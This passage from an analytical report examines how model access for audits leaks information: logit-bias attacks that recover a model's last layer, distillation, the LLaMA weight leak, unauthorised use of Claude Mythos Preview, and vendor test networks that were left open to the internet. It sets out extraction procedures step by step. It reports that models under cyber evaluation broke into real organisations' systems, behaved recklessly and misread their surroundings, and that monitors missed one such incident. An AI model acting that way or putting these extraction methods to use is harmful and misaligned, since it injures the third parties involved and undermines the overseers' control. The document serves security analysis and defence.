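Public interfaces returned log-probabilities instead of logits, but this gave little protection. A log-probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token in the list, so the differences between tokens' scores are unchanged. In the first section's example, "mat" scores 0.7 higher than "sofa" on either scale.

A bigger obstacle was that OpenAI returned log-probabilities only for the five likeliest tokens, out of about 100,000 in GPT-4's vocabulary. Attackers got around this with another option, "logit bias", which lets customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Customers use it to block unwanted words or force a certain format. The attack works as follows:

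1. The attacker sends a prompt and notes the likeliest token.
2. The attacker sends the prompt again with the same large bias on four other tokens, which lifts them into the top five.
3. Subtracting the bias from their log-probabilities gives the gap between each of the four and the likeliest token.
4. The attacker repeats this for the next four tokens until the whole vocabulary is covered.
5. The attacker repeats everything with new prompts until the rank stops rising.

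For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each prompt takes about 25,000 queries. Attacking a model with a width of 4,096 takes slightly more than 4,096 prompts, or about 100 million queries. An attacker who wants only the width can query slightly more than 4,096 tokens per prompt, which reduces the total to about 4 million queries. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number further by forcing the model to repeat one token, so that each repetition served as a new prompt.

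### What Carlini and colleagues recovered

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five models that were available in January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
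| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The paper's main text also reports copying the layer itself from all five models, but according to the notes to its results, the researchers ran the full attack only on ada and babbage, to protect the weights of the other three. For ada and babbage, the copied weights had a typical error of at most 0.0007 after the researchers aligned them with the real ones, which an attacker couldn't do without already having the real weights.

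The last layer is also a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, it has about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), roughly 2% of the total. A thief with only this layer can't run the model. The earlier layers include nonlinear steps, whose outputs are not weighted sums of their inputs, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. They saw no immediate practical consequences and mainly wanted to show that outsiders could take exact information from a commercial model.

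OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The defences that Carlini and colleagues suggested all have drawbacks. Removing logit bias would stop the attack but take away a feature that customers use, though replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve one of its main uses. Refusing queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding noise to the logits makes them less useful to everyone. A developer can also pad the last layer with fake dimensions to mislead attackers about its width, as the researchers did to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide.

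These defences may not work for an audit interface. Access level AL2 includes log-probabilities, and AL3 includes full logits. With full logits, an attacker gets a whole column from each query and needs slightly more than 4,096 queries, rather than 100 million, to copy the last layer of a model with a width of 4,096. An ordinary evaluation could easily involve that many prompts, so a query limit would probably not help. A developer who gives evaluators full logits should assume that they can work out the last layer, up to a linear transformation.

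### The same leak as an audit tool

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta discovered the same weakness at about the same time (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000 and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only raise the measured rank and designers usually choose powers of two. The second reason is weak, since babbage-002's width of 1,536 is not a power of two. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the guess.

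Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in using the pattern to identify models. The set of outputs a model can produce depends on its last layer, and two different models almost never share the same set. The researchers tested copies of a small open model that its developers had saved at several points in its training, and found that an output from one copy fitted only that copy's set.

This would let a customer notice an unannounced update. If the outputs for a prompt change but still fit the old set, the developer has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only the earlier layers. If they no longer fit, the last layer has changed too. An auditor without access to the weights could use the same test to check that the model on sale is the one they evaluated. The test is less reliable for catching a company that secretly resells someone else's open model, because the company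 can avoid a match by fine-tuning the model slightly.

Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the benefits outweigh the harm and that developers don't need to change their interfaces. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability, mainly because somebody might extend it to more layers. Nobody has published such an extension for a commercial model, so leaving the interfaces alone looks reasonable for now, at least if a developer would lose only the model's width. But a customer who knows a model's output set also needs far fewer queries to get the full list of probabilities for a new prompt, about 800 instead of 20,000 by Finlayson and colleagues' estimate, which makes it cheaper to collect data for training an imitation.

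### Attacks without log-probabilities

Hiding the log-probabilities slows the attack but doesn't stop it. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the choice changes, and the bias needed equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. For prompt B in the toy example, "sofa" overtakes "mat" once its bias exceeds 1.4. The most efficient version of this attack that Carlini and colleagues tested needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when they could see log-probabilities.

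The gaps between logits don't determine the logits themselves, because adding the same amount, such as 5, to every logit changes neither the gaps nor the probabilities. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) found a way to recover this shared amount from rounding errors. A computer stores each number with a fixed count of binary digits, so the step between neighbouring numbers it can store doubles at every power of two, including 32.

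Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the attacker adds biases that should bring the first to 32 and the second very slightly higher. Above 32, the steps between representable numbers are too large to store the difference, so the tokens tie, and in this example the first wins ties. If the logits are 29.875 and 27.875 instead, the same biases bring both to just under 32, where the steps are half as large, so the difference is stored and the second token wins. The choice of token therefore reveals which pair of logits the model has, even though the gap is 2 in both cases.

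With this method, Chen and Gong copied the whole last layer of a tiny public model, again up to a linear transformation, using only its choices of token. The model had a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64, and the attack took 1.4 to 2.7 million choices. At the same rate per logit, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 would take about 11 billion choices. They also recovered individual logits through three widely used programs for running models, but only on their own machines, not through a company's service.

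They propose subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. In their tests, this removed all 2,578 cases in which the choice of token had revealed the shared amount. The subtraction doesn't change the gaps between logits, so it doesn't prevent the attack by Carlini and colleagues.

In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), Liu and Moitra proved that an efficient algorithm can use queries to learn any model in a broad class that includes hidden Markov models, an early type of language model. This is weak evidence about modern language models, since the proof depends on a simplified mathematical structure.

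### Reconstruction and distillation

Reconstruction means recovering a model's actual weights, whereas distillation means training a new "student" model to imitate the answers of an existing "teacher". *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise separates copying what a model does from recovering its parameters or architecture.

A complete reconstruction would behave like the original on every input, including inputs the attacker never tried. A distilled student is a different network that resembles the teacher mainly on the kinds of questions used to train it, so it might lack a rare skill or a hidden backdoor. The attacker also has to pay for the training, but distillation needs only ordinary text and can copy abilities that depend on the whole network.

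Past attacks also suggest that distillation is the more practical threat to large models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces extraction through query interfaces back to 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues copied linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with high accuracy. For commercial language models, it lists only the partial recovery by Carlini and colleagues.

Log-probabilities also help with distillation. If the teacher completes "The cat sat on the" with "mat", a student that sees only the text learns about that one token. With log-probabilities, it also learns the probability the teacher assigned to each alternative.

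Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack was more dangerous than distillation. On present evidence, distillation seems the greater risk for an interface that returns only outputs, particularly during an audit. Someone with an evaluator's credential can collect a helpful-only model's answers and raw chain of thought, and train a student model on both. Hiding the log-probabilities would do little to prevent this.

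### What activations and gradients add

Someone who sees activations as well as logits can recover the true weights of the last layer. In the toy model, prompt A gives activations of 1 and 2 and a logit of 2 for "mat", while prompt B gives activations of 2 and 2 and a logit of 3. If the unknown weights are *w* and *v*, then *w* + 2*v* = 2 and 2*w* + 2*v* = 3. The only solution is *w* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, which are the true weights. For a real model, the attacker needs a number of prompts about equal to the model's width.

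Activations from every layer could allow an attacker to recover more of the model. With outputs alone, an attacker has to work backwards through the nonlinear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no way to do that. Activations show the inputs and outputs of each layer, so the attacker can try to fit the layers one at a time. This is still much harder than solving two equations, and none of the work described here has done it for a large language model. It would also take a lot of data, so limits on how much activation data an auditor may take away offer some protection.

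Gradients can reveal activations that a developer has withheld. In the first section's example, the gradient for the second weight of "mat" was about 0.7, which is the second activation, 2, multiplied by the probability of *not* choosing "mat", 0.35. Anyone who sees the gradient and the probability can divide the gradient by 0.35 to get the activation, and can then use activations and logits to find the weights. A developer who returns gradients for the last layer's weights therefore gains little by hiding that layer's input activations.

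An attacker can learn more from gradients with respect to the input. As Carlini and colleagues recount, Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker with such gradients could copy a small two-layer network almost exactly. The network used ReLU units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold and then increase linearly. The gradient jumps when a unit switches on, and the jump reveals information about that unit's weights.

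Later researchers avoided the need for gradient access by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changed. This is impractical for language models because their inputs are discrete tokens, which can't be changed by a small amount. An interface that returns gradients would remove this obstacle, but two others would remain. Language models contain attention and other components that these attacks can't handle, and they are vastly larger than any network copied this way.

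### An audit query that returns only a difference

An audit can also be designed to keep the model's individual outputs hidden. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) does this for audits that test whether a model favours some groups of people over others. The auditor learns a bias probe, which is a function that compares the model's decisions for people from different groups. To learn it, the auditor submits data for one person from each group, and the model's owner returns only the differences between the decisions.

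Suppose a bank's model approves a loan (1) or refuses it (0), and each query compares one applicant from each of two groups. The answer is the first applicant's result minus the second's, so it is −1, 0 or +1. If ten pairs produce three answers of +1, one of −1 and six of 0, the average is 0.2, so the estimated approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for the first group. How the applicants are paired doesn't affect the expected result, as long as each group's applicants are representative, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages.

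An answer of 0 hides whether the bank would approve both applicants or neither. But +1 reveals both decisions, because it can only mean that the first applicant gets a loan and the second doesn't. After one such answer, an auditor who could choose any pairs could learn the decision for everyone in the first group by pairing each of them with the refused applicant, since each answer would then equal that person's decision.

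Ajarra and Basu prevent this by fixing the way pairs are drawn before the audit starts. The auditor may skip a pair but can't assemble new ones. They note that unrestricted pairs can also reveal the individual predictions of simple linear classifiers. Much of the protection therefore comes from the restriction on pairing.

The paper's central security claim is that recovering the model from bias probes is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Ajarra and Basu prove a narrower result about planning the queries. Given a finite list of candidate models and a finite list of permitted queries, it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of those queries, no larger than a given budget, would tell all the candidates apart.

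I would treat this hardness result as a statement about planning an efficient attack. It doesn't show that the answers are safe to release. An attacker doesn't need the smallest possible set of queries and can ask more. If the list of candidates is short, the attacker can easily cross off each one that disagrees with the answers. The same planning problem is just as hard for ordinary queries that return individual predictions, yet attackers have used those to copy models since 2016.

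Ajarra and Basu's experiments provide some direct evidence that their method leaks less. They tested small classifiers, not language models, on public datasets about reoffending, credit and students. Their method revealed fewer individual predictions than one that reconstructs the model, although this measure favours a method that returns only differences. Their method was also accurate, with an error of about 0.00002 in estimating the gap between two groups in the reoffending data, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier method.

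Bias probes suit questions about average differences between groups. An evaluator has to read a language model's answers to find out whether it will help with a cyberattack, and may need its activations to look for a backdoor.

Even in a fairness audit, the auditor has to consider that the owner might lie. Ajarra and Basu's version queries several similar pairs and takes the most common answer. When an adversary tampered with answers at a rate of 40%, the error on the reoffending data rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. Their guarantee assumes the chance of a false answer is always below one half, but a dishonest bank could lie every time an answer would expose it. Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors couldn't detect manipulation from individual predictions alone, and an auditor who receives only differences has even less to check.

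## Access given to outside researchers and testers: LLaMA, Claude Mythos Preview and the test environments of 2026

Few audits can work from differences between answers alone, so a developer that wants outside testing must decide where the model will run and who controls the machines around it. It can send researchers the weights, let outsiders query a model it hosts, or connect a hosted model to a test environment someone else built. Each arrangement has gone wrong in public, and each time the developer had different options afterwards.

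| Arrangement | Case | What the developer relied on | What it could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers receive the weights | LLaMA, 2023 | Choosing the recipients | Nothing about copies already made |
| Outsiders query a hosted model | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Accounts in an environment for vendors | Close the accounts |
| A tester connects the model to its own simulated network | Irregular's tests, 2026 | The network having no route to the internet | Stop the tests, but not undo their effects on outsiders |

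### LLaMA and the file that Meta couldn't recall

In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a language model it was still developing, to approved outside researchers. The full model, including the weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users' computers. Hurel and colleagues base their account on a letter that US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent to Mark Zuckerberg that June. The senators wrote that Meta had released LLaMA without "restricting access to the underlying data, software, and model".

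The approval process controlled who got a copy from Meta, but it couldn't stop those researchers from making further copies. The version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights takes up only 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, a common way of storing them, and fits on a cheap memory stick.

A developer can revoke a credential because a server checks it every time someone connects. Someone running a copied model on their own machine never connects to the developer's server, so the developer can't block them. BitTorrent makes recovery even harder because everyone who downloads part of a file can also supply that part to others. Meta could ask a website to remove a link to LLaMA, but it couldn't delete the copies. A hidden mark in each researcher's copy might have identified the source of the leak, but Meta still couldn't have recovered the file.

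Screening also protects less as the number of recipients grows. Suppose 200 researchers each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights or having them stolen. The chance that at least one copy gets out is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Stricter screening that halved each person's risk would lower that chance only to about 63%.

Hurel and colleagues class the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors along with inadequate protection. That describes Meta's part in the leak, but someone also had to upload the files to BitTorrent. A developer planning a similar release therefore also has to allow for a recipient, or a thief, who publishes the weights on purpose.

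Sharing the weights did have a large advantage for research, because anyone with the file had white-box access with no time limit and no monitoring by Meta. Developers prefer hosted access, which takes away much of that freedom but lets them end the access.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* puts the number at 40 large technology firms, while VKTR mentions only a dozen partners. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group of other people had also been using the model. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members collect information about unreleased AI models.

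According to Bloomberg's sources, the group got in by using the access to Anthropic's systems that one member had through working for an Anthropic contractor, and by guessing the model's online location. The group based its guess on how Anthropic had named earlier models, information that had leaked in a breach of the AI training company Mercor.

The public evidence for the different parts of this story varies in quality:

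| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Someone had reported unauthorised access through a third-party vendor's environment, and Anthropic was investigating | Anthropic's statement |
| Anthropic had no evidence at the time of effects on its core systems or beyond the vendor environment | Anthropic's statement |
| The group could use the model | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
| A contractor's employee took part, and the group guessed the location | Bloomberg's sources |
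| The access began on the day Anthropic announced the programme | Bloomberg's sources |
| The group didn't use the model for cyberattacks | Bloomberg's sources |

The demonstration that The Next Web describes is better evidence than an anonymous account, but it shows only that the group could use the model, not how or when the group gained access. Techopedia noted that Anthropic had not said when the access happened or whether anyone had removed data. Techopedia's own sources linked the activity to an external development platform, not to the systems customers normally use to reach Anthropic's models.

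Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* calls the incident a breach that may have exposed several of Anthropic's models. Anthropic did not confirm this. The accounts describe people sending prompts to a hosted model, which neither requires nor produces a copy of the weights.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the model was protected partly by the obscurity of its address. An obscure address keeps out people who don't know the naming scheme, but it offers no protection once the scheme leaks, and it doesn't show who is allowed to use the model. The contractor's account was apparently genuine, so it would have passed a validity check. The system probably didn't check whether that account had permission to use this particular model. Microsoft's mail servers had a similar gap when they accepted a real Microsoft key without checking that it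 was valid for business accounts.

Anthropic could end this kind of access on its own by closing an account or moving the model. In an earlier case, in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other temporary access, with relaxed filters, to test each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly afterwards over a dispute about its terms of use, though both companies said this had nothing to do with the tests.

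A host can withdraw access only from an intruder it knows about. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used Mythos Preview continuously since its release and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests but doesn't prove that the company learned of the problem from outside. Tom's Hardware adds that the group stuck to simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attracting attention. By that account, the group didn't use the model to attack anyone because it was being cautious, not because Anthropic stopped it. Closing the accounts also wouldn't recover any answers the group had saved, which it could use to train an imitation of the model.

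In August, Anthropic said a company-wide security effort had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The effort began in early April, before Bloomberg's report, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic learned from the incident.

### The test networks that were not sealed

Testers check whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by building a simulated network, hiding a piece of information on one of its machines and telling the model to retrieve it. The model usually stays on the developer's servers and sends commands to a machine inside the network. The exercise is safe only if that machine can't reach real systems. Engineers ensure this with egress control, which limits and checks what may leave an environment. The strictest version blocks every outgoing connection except the one to the model.

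In 2026, Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests for the leading AI developers, ran some of them on machines with internet access, although the prompts told the models they had none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection until late July. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular's statement that this was no "sandbox escape", a sandbox being an isolated computing environment. That is accurate, because there was no technical barrier for the models to break.

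Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, a different kind of failure in which the models got through a barrier in the test environment. On 23 July it started reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents, covering six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

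This first search, which relied on AI agents, was quick but missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. In a follow-up published in September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, found while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

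The wider search is reassuring, though it relied on one of Anthropic's own models to recognise the problem. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning text after a run. It found that they would have missed one of the known incidents because they classified the environment as simulated, based on that reasoning. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

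Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence about their surroundings in a biased way, though it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Better-behaved models might have reduced the harm, but closing the connection would have prevented it regardless of what the models believed.

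### One cause or several

Three other developers had the same problem with the same supplier. Meta blamed a configuration error by the testing firm, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its case on 4 August, six days after hearing from Irregular. Google did not confirm its case until September. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular then described all four companies' cases as one issue, which it had told the developers about in late July. She argues that one badly configured test environment is evidence about how a supplier was managed, whereas four companies separately losing control of their models would have been evidence about the models.

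*Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario. Irregular's staff had invented a company as the target and hadn't noticed that its name matched a real internet domain. The name would have done no harm on an isolated network, but the assumption that the network was isolated had also failed.

Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, which doesn't fit this account. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He also complained that outsiders can't check anything in Irregular's post, which doesn't give the number of incidents. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* also found few details about the repairs.

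The common cause is well supported, since the developers and Irregular all describe unintended internet access in Irregular's environments. The claim that a single scenario was involved is not well supported. Anthropic's cases date back to January and Google's to May, so it seems more likely that the same wrong assumption about internet access affected several scenarios over a period of months. Competitors that hire the same tester are all exposed to its mistakes.

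### Why nobody noticed for months

Irregular's explanation is that this kind of test is hard to monitor because the logs are full of attacks that the testers asked for. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps. A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures supports this explanation. A monitor that caught all six bad runs but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 1,410 false alarms, so staff would have to examine about 236 alerts for each bad run.

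On a network that is supposed to have no internet access, any successful connection to an outside address means that something is wrong, whatever the model was trying to do. An alert based only on addresses would have produced few false alarms, and nobody would have needed to judge whether an attack was part of the exercise. A test before each run, in which someone tries to open an outside web page from inside the environment, would also have produced few false alarms. Microsoft lacked an equally easy alert for the forged tokens of 2023.

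Testers can't use this shortcut when they want the models to have internet access. Irregular argues that some tests need it, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July. It allowed them to attack only a list of simulated networks, but hadn't told them explicitly how they could use the internet. OpenAI reports 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of which involved one of its own models.

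The institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. Detection had taken three days, compared with roughly seven months for Anthropic's earliest case. The two delays aren't quite comparable, because the institute knew that the connection was open and had a reason to watch it, while Irregular and its customers thought there was nothing to watch.

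### What the companies changed

Anthropic admitted in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Its earlier security work had missed evaluations, and third-party evaluations above all. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices:

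| What happened before | What Anthropic now asks for |
|---|---|
| Both companies assumed that the network was sealed | No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation |
| The prompt stated that the model had no internet access | The prompt instructs the model not to use the internet, and lists the permitted targets and actions |
| Automated reviews usually covered a sample of transcripts after the tests | Continuous monitoring that alerts a person and ends any run that leaves its scope |
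| Testers learned about gaps from real runs | The model first tries to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox |
| Some tasks had no reachable target | Testers confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its target looks for other routes |

The change to the prompt matters because "You should not access the internet" remains a clear instruction even if the block fails. "You do not have internet access" only describes the machine, so if the description turns out to be false, the prompt gives no guidance on what the model may do. The new instruction can back up egress control but can't replace it.

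Anthropic resumed outside testing with these practices in place. It also built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the known incidents. This is limited evidence about future incidents, since Anthropic designed the monitors with the known ones in mind. A review of its internal tests found that Anthropic, like outside suppliers, had badly configured several sandboxes. Models had made use of these, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

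OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees the scope of outside tests, approves internet access and reduced safeguards, handles credentials and reports incidents. Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of models' actions and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also promised a white paper on good practice, without giving a date. These steps are sensible, but a developer can't verify most of them from outside.

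### Why evaluation access is unusually sensitive

Evaluators often work with the safeguards switched off, because otherwise they would mostly be testing the filters rather than the model. The models in Irregular's tests kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products. Anthropic later calculated that the classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The tests had therefore deliberately removed a working second barrier when the first one didn't exist. The problem extends to Anthropic's partners, who use Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for defensive work.

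Several organisations also share the responsibility, so each can easily assume that another has done the checking. In Irregular's tests, the prompt included an assurance about a network that a different company ran. With Mythos Preview, the chain reportedly ran from Anthropic through a vendor environment to a contractor and one of its employees. A commentary in SC Media points out that customers depend on infrastructure they can't inspect, and may not learn whether a fault affected their tests unless the evaluator kept a record of each run.

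Time pressure and financial incentives make careful checking less likely. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations before a model's release. WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no uniform rules to follow, have less power than the companies they assess and face potential conflicts of interest. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason not to delay a release for another day of network checks. More companies may soon be in this position, because six large developers and chipmakers pledged at the White House in September to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

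The remaining danger is that a temporary account outlives its project, which Hurel and colleagues call access persistence. Their example is a folder of guidance on training data that a contractor of Anthropic had left open to anyone, but that was a mistake in sharing settings, not an old account that still worked. The two 2026 cases didn't depend on a forgotten login either, since the contractor's employee in the Mythos Preview case reportedly still had the job. The Microsoft key that still worked two years after its planned retirement is better evidence, though it comes from outside AI.

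Evaluation projects can nevertheless easily produce such accounts. They last a few weeks, involve people from several organisations and often end in the rush before a release. A developer's personnel department knows when one of its own employees leaves and can have the account closed, but when an evaluator's employee changes jobs, the developer finds out only if the evaluator tells it.

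## Logs and gateways that hold secrets

Even if a developer closes an evaluator's account on the last day of a project, logs at several companies still contain the evaluator's prompts, the model's answers and sometimes working passwords. An intruder who copies one of these logs gets its contents without needing the account.

### The path of one request

When a programmer asks an AI coding agent why a program won't start, the agent may read a configuration file that contains a cloud password and send the text to a model in its prompt. Security Arsenal describes a decoy server that received a real request from a coding agent. The request contained the conversation so far, a file listing, folder paths and a list of every tool the agent could run on the programmer's machine.

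Many requests go first to a gateway, which sits between applications and model providers (Microsoft, 2026). An organisation can run its own gateway with open-source software such as LiteLLM, or use a commercial router such as OpenRouter, which forwards the request to a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines. Sometimes a reseller sits between the router and the host. According to a 2026 paper reported on by Coin Insider, each company along the way decrypts the request and re-encrypts it for the next, so each can read the prompt and any keys in it.

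| Place | What it may keep | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway or router | Prompts, answers, and the keys to accounts with model suppliers | To forward requests, bill for them and trace faults |
| Reseller | Prompts and answers | The same |
| Host or model developer | Prompts and answers | To catch abuse, run the service or train models |
| Monitoring tool | Error messages, with parts of the request that caused them | To find faults |
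| Analytics supplier | Names, email addresses and browser details | To learn how customers use a website |
| Evaluation archive | Test questions, answers, reasoning text and scores | To let others check a result later |

Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* says that suppliers may keep copies of prompts for days, months or indefinitely. *Is OpenRouter safe?* (2026), an article by the competing vendor nexos.ai, says that OpenRouter doesn't store prompts by default, but that the supplier receiving the request may follow different rules.

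The copies add up because a coding agent typically resends the whole conversation at each step. If the agent makes 20 requests and reads the password after the fifth, the remaining 15 all contain it. If the gateway, the host and a monitoring tool each log those requests in full, the password ends up in 45 records.

### Why logs collect what the core system protects

A well-run service stores its customers' passwords only as hashes, scrambled values that are impractical to reverse, and keeps its own keys in a vault that releases them only to approved programs. A log bypasses both protections because it copies whatever text passes through the service. Engineers also have good reason to log everything and let many colleagues read the logs, since they can't know in advance which detail will explain a fault.

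Secrets can appear in a model's outputs as well as in its prompts. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), LiteLLM's developers found that the coding agent Claude Code sometimes put a user's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub in the body of a response. Any gateway that logged response bodies could have stored the token.

Filters can remove keys in standard formats before a gateway stores them, but they miss secrets with no fixed format, such as an evaluator's unpublished test questions. Encryption doesn't always protect secrets either. OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that researchers used weaker models to recover keys and passwords from encrypted reasoning text in public logs. The text came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services.

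Secrets also survive for a long time in archives that nobody checks. Ayrey found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets (*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*). The owner of a leaked key can make every copy useless by replacing it, but there is no such remedy for a leaked conversation or test question.

### DeepSeek's open log database

In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz examined the public internet addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and found a database that anyone could open and run commands on without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories in plain text, secret keys and details of internal services. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January.

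The entries went back to 6 January, but that doesn't show how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it. Wiz didn't report any exposure of model weights. DeepSeek had just published the weights of its best-known model, R1, so its logs were more confidential than those weights.

### OpenAI's analytics supplier

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its API, the interface through which programs query its models. On 8 November 2025, Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign against its staff, and the next day it learned that an intruder had exported customer data. It gave OpenAI a copy of the affected dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI disclosed the breach a day later.

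The dataset contained API customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. It didn't include prompts, answers, passwords, API keys or payment details, and OpenAI's own systems were not affected. OpenAI's notice gives the date of discovery but not how long the intruder had access.

The harm was smaller than in DeepSeek's case mainly because Mixpanel had never received the more sensitive data. Still, an attacker could use a list of API key holders to try to trick them into giving up their keys. OpenAI warned customers about this and stopped using Mixpanel.

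### Two attacks on LiteLLM

A gateway holds keys for every model supplier it connects to, so it is a more valuable target than most logs. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A publishing token stolen through Trivy, a program that scans software for flaws | A master key that LiteLLM had published by mistake and never revoked |
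| Time online | About 40 minutes | Under two hours on PyPI, and about two and a half hours for ready-made Docker packages |
| What the malware sought | Cloud, database and server credentials, private encryption keys, command histories | Similar credentials, plus logins for AI tools and the gateway's stored supplier keys |
| Not affected | LiteLLM's official Docker package | Earlier versions, and customers using LiteLLM's private registry |

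The March attack began on 19 March, when a criminal group called TeamPCP altered Trivy, a security scanner. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without fixing which version to use, so it ran the altered copy, which took the token for publishing on PyPI. The scanner was in effect a privileged interface, because it could read the build system's secrets. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that investigators think the group chooses such tools because they have this access.

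LiteLLM (2026) estimates that the poisoned versions were online for about 40 minutes, but the malware still collected a lot of data. The security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security. KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) cites a similar count from another firm, CloudSEK, of more than 2,500 organisations. These figures indicate how widely the secrets were spread but don't measure how many companies intruders later entered.

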